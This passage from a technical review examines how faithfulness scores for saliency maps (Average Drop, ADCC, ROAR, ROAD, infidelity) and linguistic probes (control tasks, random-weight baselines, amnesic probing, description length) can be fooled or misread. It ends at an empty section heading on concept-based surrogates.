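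Cohen and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and use an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the 10 to 50% of patches that a map ranks highest. They prompt the generator for the classifier's second-ranked class. If the top two classes are "dog" and "fox", they prompt for a fox, and the map gets credit only if the classifier then predicts "fox". This method separated real maps from random ones better than deleting, blurring or averaging pixels did.

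When the generator paints in a new object, such as a fox, it adds evidence as well as removing it. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that point the generator often gets the desired answer by adding another object, but this could also happen with smaller areas. The generator also has trouble filling scattered pixels, which may put methods with scattered highlights at a disadvantage. One such method, SmoothGrad, came first on the older scores for convolutional networks but lost its lead on the new one. Cohen and colleagues suspect that distribution shift had raised its older scores because its highlights are scattered. This is plausible, but the generator's trouble with scattered pixels could also explain part of the change.

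The method also works only for classes the generator can draw. Cohen and colleagues cite its closer agreement with human preferences as further support, but Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction implies that this agreement is evidence of plausibility and provides little evidence of faithfulness.

### Maps that highlight everything

Some scores fail even when the altered image looks perfectly natural. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measures the percentage of confidence lost:

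Average Drop = 100 · max(0, y − o) / y, averaged over images

where y is the confidence for the full image and o is the confidence for the multiplied one. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which o is higher than y.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, designed a useless map to exploit these scores. Their Fake-CAM assigns 1 to every pixel except the one in the top left corner, which gets 0. Multiplying by it leaves the image practically unchanged, so the confidence hardly moves. These are the results for a network called VGG-16 on 50,000 photographs:

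| Score | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0.15 | 66.42 | 26.13 |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 45.51 | 5.92 | 24.75 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 32.87 | 11.12 | 9.52 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 35.70 | 19.56 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, and the best Average Increase on four. It scored poorly on Deletion for all six, because a map that ranks nearly all pixels equally can't distinguish the ones that matter. Insertion was less reliable, and on VGG-16 it scored Fake-CAM well above Grad-CAM.

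Poppi and colleagues responded with a combined score, ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

Coherency is high if the map stays the same when recomputed on the image multiplied by the map. Complexity is the average brightness of the map, and Average Drop is now a fraction. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

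Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, got around this repair, ADCC, with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. The map only dims the picture, which most classifiers tolerate. If the coherency is 1, the complexity 0.5 and the drop 10%, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.76 that Grad-CAM scored on the three ResNets Poppi and colleagues tested.

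Domeniconi and colleagues then looked for a score that agrees with a known answer. They pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Wally?* books and trained networks to name the shapes. Since the backgrounds gave no clue to the shape, a good map should highlight only the shape. Of all the scores they compared, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with this standard. ROAD, which correlated more strongly, fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. It then takes the network's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels and subtracts its confidence after removing the most relevant. Replacing Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula gave an even stronger correlation.

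Their standard also has a weakness, since a network might recognise a triangle from one corner and ignore the rest, but it is more informative than a leaderboard of unchecked scores. Such leaderboards are still in use. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) acknowledges the Fake-CAM problem but still relies mainly on ADCC, the frequency of confidence increases and one other confidence-based score.

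### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a map as a set of predictions. If Φ is the map for input x, and I is a random change to that input, then

infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in output that the map predicts, I · Φ, and the actual drop, so a perfect score is zero.

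In the four-patch example, the faithful map assigns 0.30 to the head, 0.10 to the body and nothing to the grass and sky. If the tester replaces one patch at a time with a grey square, the map's errors are 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.40, so its infidelity is (0.01 + 0.16)/4 = 0.0425. A map that lists the total drop for each patch, including 0.40 for the sky, has an infidelity of zero. With seamless replacement, the faithful map scores zero and the other map scores 0.0425.

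Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible map depends on the distribution of changes to the input. The best map is the gradient for tiny changes to single pixels, and it gives Shapley values for a certain random choice of feature subsets. Shapley values divide credit by averaging each feature's effect over every order of adding the features.

They also tested infidelity in a case where the answer was approximately known. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and each of two networks relied on only one of the halves. Sixteen people saw maps and guessed which half the network was using. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, and 47 to 53% of the time with three standard kinds of map. This is good evidence for infidelity when the changes to the image match the question. They matched here because each change removed one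 half of the image, and participants had to guess which half the network used.

Their other score, max-sensitivity, measures stability. It is the largest change in the map that a small change in the input can cause:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all inputs y within distance r of x

Max-sensitivity measures the most an explanation changes under small changes to the input. A lower score is meant to be better, because an explanation that changes completely when a few pixels change slightly is hard to trust. But a map that assigns the same value to every pixel of every image gets a perfect score of zero without using the network at all. A faithful map may have to change sharply if the network's own behaviour does, so the score can penalise a map that accurately reflects a fragile network.

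Yeh and colleagues point out both problems, and their results contain an example. On a large set of photographs, the map they designed to minimise infidelity had an infidelity of 0.04 and a max-sensitivity of 1.33. The plain gradient was more stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.16, but its infidelity was 0.25.

Stability can still be useful alongside another score. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient maps over slightly noisy copies of handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. The drop in max-sensitivity shows that smoothing made the maps more stable, but the infidelity score was needed to show that it didn't make them less accurate.

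### Disagreement without any distribution shift

These scores can contradict one another even with natural inputs and no noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this using a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps, highlighting the top two features of each.

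| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map does best on one score. The top map exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two highest-scoring features produce an output of only 1 by themselves, because the features work in combination. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification. It could mean that these features are enough to produce the answer, that the answer depends on them, or that their scores predict the effect of changing them, so someone has to specify which.

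The intended use can help settle this. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the Shapley ranking for such notices, but they don't claim that it settles how lenders should choose reasons.

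Sarpong and Commey (2026) defend attribution on similar grounds in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that every method makes assumptions, so its results have meaning only relative to choices such as the distribution of changes, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. By this standard, "greying out the sky lowers the confidence most" is a true and useful statement about the dog classifier, perhaps for someone worried about damaged cameras, but it is a mistake to read it as "the classifier uses the sky to recognise dogs".

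Reporting how the image was altered makes that error easier to spot, but it can't show that the classifier's response reflects what it learned about dogs. It also doesn't fix the problem Fake-CAM exposed. The definition of Average Drop has always specified how to alter the image, and a map that highlights almost everything still scores best.

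## Retraining after removal, a repair that let new information leak in

If a classifier reacts oddly to grey squares because it has never seen any, an obvious remedy is to train it on pictures with grey squares. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which scores an attribution method over a whole dataset:

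1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

A larger fall in accuracy is supposed to mean a better method.

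Hooker and colleagues showed how much retraining matters by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained classifier reached 63.53%. Most of the drop that a deletion test would have recorded therefore came from distribution shift.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tested ROAR on artificial data with 4 informative features and 12 useless ones, ranked in exactly the wrong order, so that the useless ones were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held steady until the 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

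### Worse than random

The table gives the accuracy of classifiers retrained on photographs with 90% of their pixels removed, so lower is better. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

| Ranking | Bird species | Dishes of food |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
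| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that the gradient, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients were no better than guessing, but most of these methods did much worse than guessing. Taken literally, the SmoothGrad row means that the 90% of pixels it ranks highest contain almost nothing a classifier needs. A ranking that avoids the informative pixels that well must contain some information about where they are, unless the test was flawed.

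### What the shape of a hole reveals

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied explanation methods that train two networks together, one to choose which pixels to show and the other to classify the image from those pixels. On handwritten digits, such a pair reached 96.0% accuracy with one visible pixel per image, because the first network recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues warned that a classifier retrained under ROAR could learn to read such a code.

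Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that with ordinary attribution maps, too, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. They call this problem class information leakage.

Suppose a classifier tells giraffes from tortoises, and both animals appear against the same kinds of scenery. A faithful map highlights the animal, so ROAR paints the whole animal grey. This removes all the original evidence but leaves a tall hole in the giraffe pictures and a low, wide hole in the tortoise pictures. The retrained classifier can learn that a tall hole means "giraffe" and get every picture right. Since accuracy has not fallen, the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A random ranking removes scattered pixels, whose pattern reveals nothing about the animal. If removing them lowers accuracy by even a few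 points, the random ranking scores better than the faithful map.

Rong and colleagues put the argument in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M is the mask (the record of which pixels were removed) and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

- I(x′; C) is all the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be.
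- I(C; x′ | M) is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. ROAR is meant to measure this.
- I(C; M) is what the mask's shape reveals about the class.
- I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. It is large only if the image hides the mask well.

If giraffes and tortoises are equally common, the class label carries 1 bit of information. The scenery contributes 0 bits and the shape of the hole contributes 1. The grey pixels reveal the shape, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the hole were invisible, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0, so the classifier could only guess.

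To measure the leak in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone, using a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

### Hiding the hole

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), with its noisy filling, to make the removed region harder to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

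x(i, j) = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 adjacent pixels) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal pixels)

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a classifier could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

With average-colour filling and retraining, the rankings of eight attribution methods from removing the most relevant pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the rankings from removing the least relevant first. The new filling raised this correlation to 0.61. It also meant that retraining had little effect on the rankings, since those with and without retraining now correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

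The improved agreement between the two removal orders is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that ROAD measures faithfulness. Both orders use the same maps and the same filling, so a shared bias could also make them agree.

### Scores that improve when the map is blurred

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, looked for such a bias using the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Suppose someone blurs an attribution map A to get a new map Ã, without consulting the image or the network. If X is the image and Z stands for the network and the attribution method, then

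I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

So for any given image, the blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original did.

Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all this information and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, images have two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is always the value of the left pixel. The original map points to the left or right pixel, depending on Z. When it points right, ROAR removes the right pixel and leaves the left one, which still gives the label. Processing then makes every map point left. The processed map reveals nothing about the network, but ROAR now always removes the left pixel, so a retrained classifier can only guess and the score is perfect.

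They then tested two simple operations on real maps: a Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest value nearby. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels.

| Score | Better after max-pooling | Better after Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts show only the direction of the changes, not their size, and some changes were small. Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

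The count of improved scores is not conclusive evidence against ROAR by itself, because blurring may really improve a map. The theorem allows this because ROAR uses only the ranking of the pixels, and blurring could bring information that was already in the map into the ranking.

Song and colleagues ran a comparison that is harder to explain away because it used no attribution maps. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, then retrained the model.

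| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

The rectangle does not depend on the classifier, but by ROAR's standard it would be an excellent explanation. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a classifier can recover much of the information lost in scattered gaps but little of it when the gap is solid. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the squared maps accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

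This casts doubt on the 2018 winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Their two controls, random pixels and edges, don't remove solid regions, so the comparison couldn't measure how much of the winners' lead came from removing solid regions alone. An early hint came from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing a map was enough to bring its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

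Song and colleagues would keep both tests, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps beside the scores. Smoothness figures would help readers interpret results such as those in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses ROAD to guard against leakage and reports the best overall score for its own method.

### Other repairs

ROAR can also leave evidence behind because it removes the pixels with the highest positive scores, so pixels that count strongly against the answer stay in the picture. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a retrained classifier can use those pixels. On handwritten digits, removing the top 90% of pixels ranked by integrated gradients left 97.02% accuracy, compared with 78.62% for random removal. Keeping only the top 10% gave 98.99%, so the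 same maps looked very poor when tested by removing the top pixels but excellent when tested by keeping them.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top pixels and retrain only the classifier's last layer. But the kept pixels also form a shape, so leakage could make a map look better than it is. They defend the new test partly by pointing out that integrated gradients score best on it, as theory predicts, but this is weak support if the theory is also in question.

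DiffROAR, from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compares the two ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR = accuracy after retraining on the top k% of pixels − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k%

A random ranking should have a DiffROAR score of zero. For gradient maps of ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%. DiffROAR blanks out pixels too, so mask shapes could affect the score. Shah and colleagues found much stronger evidence against gradient maps in a test with a known answer. Each image had a digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, in random order. The networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, but the gradient maps highlighted both halves.

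Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR either removes a pixel completely or leaves it intact. If two pixels each identify the class, accuracy falls only when both are gone, so ROAR can't show which one a map ranked higher. GOAR instead subtracts the map from the image a little at a time, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the result look natural before retraining. When Park and colleagues skipped the generator, every method again scored worse than random, because the retrained network learned to recognise the subtracted pattern. With the generator, GOAR agreed with known answers better than its two rivals in 17 of 18 comparisons. Those answers came from simple models of tabular data, so the result may not carry over to deep networks and photographs.

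In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) created a known order by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a set of maps. For Grad-CAM maps on one set of photographs, ROAR ranked them almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest first. This is the opposite of a preference for smooth maps. Leakage can lower the score of a solid mask that follows an object's outline, while the loss of a solid region can raise it, so the net bias is hard to predict or correct.

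Their own test fine-tunes the classifier once, on images with random parts missing, so the classifier never learns any method's mask shapes. On a scale where 1 means the correct order, it scored 0.60 on one dataset, where ROAR scored −0.99, and 1.00 on another, where ROAR scored −0.63. But random masking is not a complete defence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes text highlights that encode the answer and still pass a similar test that Jethani and colleagues had proposed.

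### A different network from the one explained

Even without any leak, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose a bird classifier relies entirely on beak colour, although wing pattern identifies the species equally well. A faithful map highlights the beak, so ROAR removes the beak from the images and retrains. The new network learns to use the wings, its accuracy holds up, and the map scores badly. A map that highlighted both beak and wings would score better, even though the original classifier never used the wings.

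Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The bird example shows how this inference can fail. A safer defence is that ROAR describes the data by estimating how much information about the class remains outside the highlighted region, for any network of that design. Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift.

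Treating ROAR results as evidence about the data suits some uses well. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to tables of personal incomes and credit card defaults. It averages the attributions into a single ranking and removes the same columns for everyone, so the choice of columns can't reveal any individual's class. The result indicates which columns are hard to replace when predicting default, but it doesn't establish which ones a particular bank's model used to turn down an applicant.

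For that purpose, the removal test has to be run on the same model that is in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by fine-tuning a language model on text with words masked out before anyone explains its predictions. The same model can then be used for both the predictions and the removal test, but only if its developer planned for the test in advance.

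## Probe and surrogate scores that measure the fitted model instead of the network

Retraining a classifier makes it hard to tell which results come from the original network and which from its replacement. Probing has a similar problem. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations:

1. Run a trained network on sentences whose words people have labelled, and save the activations for each word.
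2. Keep the network's weights fixed and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

If a part-of-speech probe is accurate, the activations must contain something that predicts the labels, but that could be only the identity of the word. The probe could learn from its own training that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, and it would score well because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Researchers nonetheless often concluded from high accuracy that the network represents parts of speech, and sometimes that it relies on them.

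### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always be an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

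selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

ELMo, an early language model, was probed using almost 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label, while a probe with a hidden layer can learn more complicated rules.

They also tested whether probes could find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". In the control version, they chose at random whether each word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task was a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations with a single weight matrix.

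| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

A part-of-speech probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3% on ELMo and a linear probe scores 97.2%, so accuracy alone slightly favours the larger probe. When the labels are random, the larger probe scores 92.8% and the linear probe 71.2%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, is therefore 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The larger probe could have memorised the real labels, which makes its accuracy weaker evidence about ELMo, though these results don't prove that it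 did. On dependencies, the larger probe was slightly better at learning arbitrary rules than at learning the grammar.

Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

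### Networks with random weights

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A probe with a hidden layer tagged parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy showed no benefit from training that layer. Selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and 1.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on memorised words when it used the trained layer.

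*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

The AI version used BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, which are labelled positive or negative. The experimenters averaged the activations over each sentence, then correlated many components of these averages with sentiment at every layer and flagged any correlation with a p-value below 0.05. They also trained a simple probe, which predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with nontrivial accuracy.

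When no real effect exists, a significance threshold of 0.05 still flags about one in twenty comparisons, so 200 comparisons would give about ten false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00025 here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicts that the flagged correlations would disappear under such a correction.

Even after the correction, a probe's ability to decode sentiment doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative. More data would only confirm that association, because it is real even though the network didn't learn it.

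A fairer test compares the trained network with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with 1,000 sentences and 100 copies of BERT with random weights, using

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

On sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers and a larger test might have detected it.

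Another experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The probe explained about 45% of the variation using the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the vectors had passed through randomised layers. It did better with the trained layers than with the randomised ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network, so the trained layers had added some geographical structure. But comparing the probe only with guessing would also have attributed to those layers the information already in the word vectors.

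### Decodable but not used

A network may carry information that it never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of sentences of mixed tense. In one design, a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for the past-tense network and 82.9% for the mixed-tense network, compared with 50% for guessing.

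Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full dataset with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, probes did about equally well whether or not the training data made tense useful.

They found the same thing in an artificial task, where the network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

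To find out what a network uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information and watched what happened to the output:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
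4. Feed the altered activations into BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
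| Part of speech, detailed | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Type of named entity | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

The probe found phrase boundaries easily, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used them. Removing dependency labels cut word prediction accuracy to 7.05%, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because it took removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

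Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses a property.

Amnesic probing removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it tests only whether the layers after the removal use that information, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The altered activations may also be unlike anything BERT produced in training, much like the photographs with grey squares. The random directions control for how much Elazar and colleagues removed, but not for every way a particular removal could disrupt the network.

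Researchers still draw broad conclusions from directions they can decode from a model's activations. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a language model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 science questions. They then scored each new answer by how far its activations lay along that direction. One small model got 61.1% of a science test right this way, compared with 41.0% when they chose the answer the model rated most probable. They conclude that the model's activations encode correctness.

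That conclusion needs evidence that the direction follows correctness rather than some other difference between the right and wrong options. The same direction scored 11 to 27 points below the models' own probabilities on a sentence-completion test, and it didn't help in choosing among free-form answers to trivia questions. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, and they attribute the trivia result to the change of format. Both explanations are possible, but the direction may also depend on the wording of a particular test's options, which would be a serious fault in a safety monitor.

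They also computed a direction from "no answer" to "correct answer". It varied much less from question to question than the direction from incorrect to correct answers, but it was usually much worse at picking the right answer. It mostly measured whether the prompt contained an answer, not whether that answer was correct.

### The case against limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour small, simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations R carry about the labels T, the right quantity is their mutual information:

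I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. The difference is the information the activations carry about the label. We can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than it. Every probe therefore underestimates the information, and the best-performing probe comes closest. Deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse.

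For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry an estimated 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues compared this with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's use of context gained only 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

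They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves a great deal of memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

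BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. As Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves, a probe that measured mutual information perfectly would therefore give the same score to any network that keeps sentences distinct, even one with random weights.

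Mutual information therefore can't be the quantity researchers want when they ask what a network has learned. Ease of extraction is a better candidate, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends treating a probe's accuracy and complexity as a trade-off, because researchers can game either one if they ignore the other.

### Counting the effort of learning

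Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible:

1. Alice sends a small batch of labels without compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that batch.
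3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next batch. A label that the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 bits for 0.99.
4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has everything.

The description length is the total number of bits. It is short only if the probe learns to predict well from few examples, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of unrelated labels has a long one.

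On ELMo's word vectors, a probe scored 96.3% on random labels and 93.7% on real parts of speech. The higher accuracy on random labels makes sense because a word always has the same random label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov, however, consider the accuracy result wrong. The random labels were much harder to learn, as measured by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels given the word vectors. They took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Description length gave the same ordering in all ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried, while the ordering by accuracy varied.

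Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomised the layers above ELMo's word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. It was 462 kilobits for the word vectors alone, so even random layers helped a good deal. Researchers still have to compare description length with that of a random network, and they need an intervention to show that the network uses the information.

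### Surrogates for concept-based explanations

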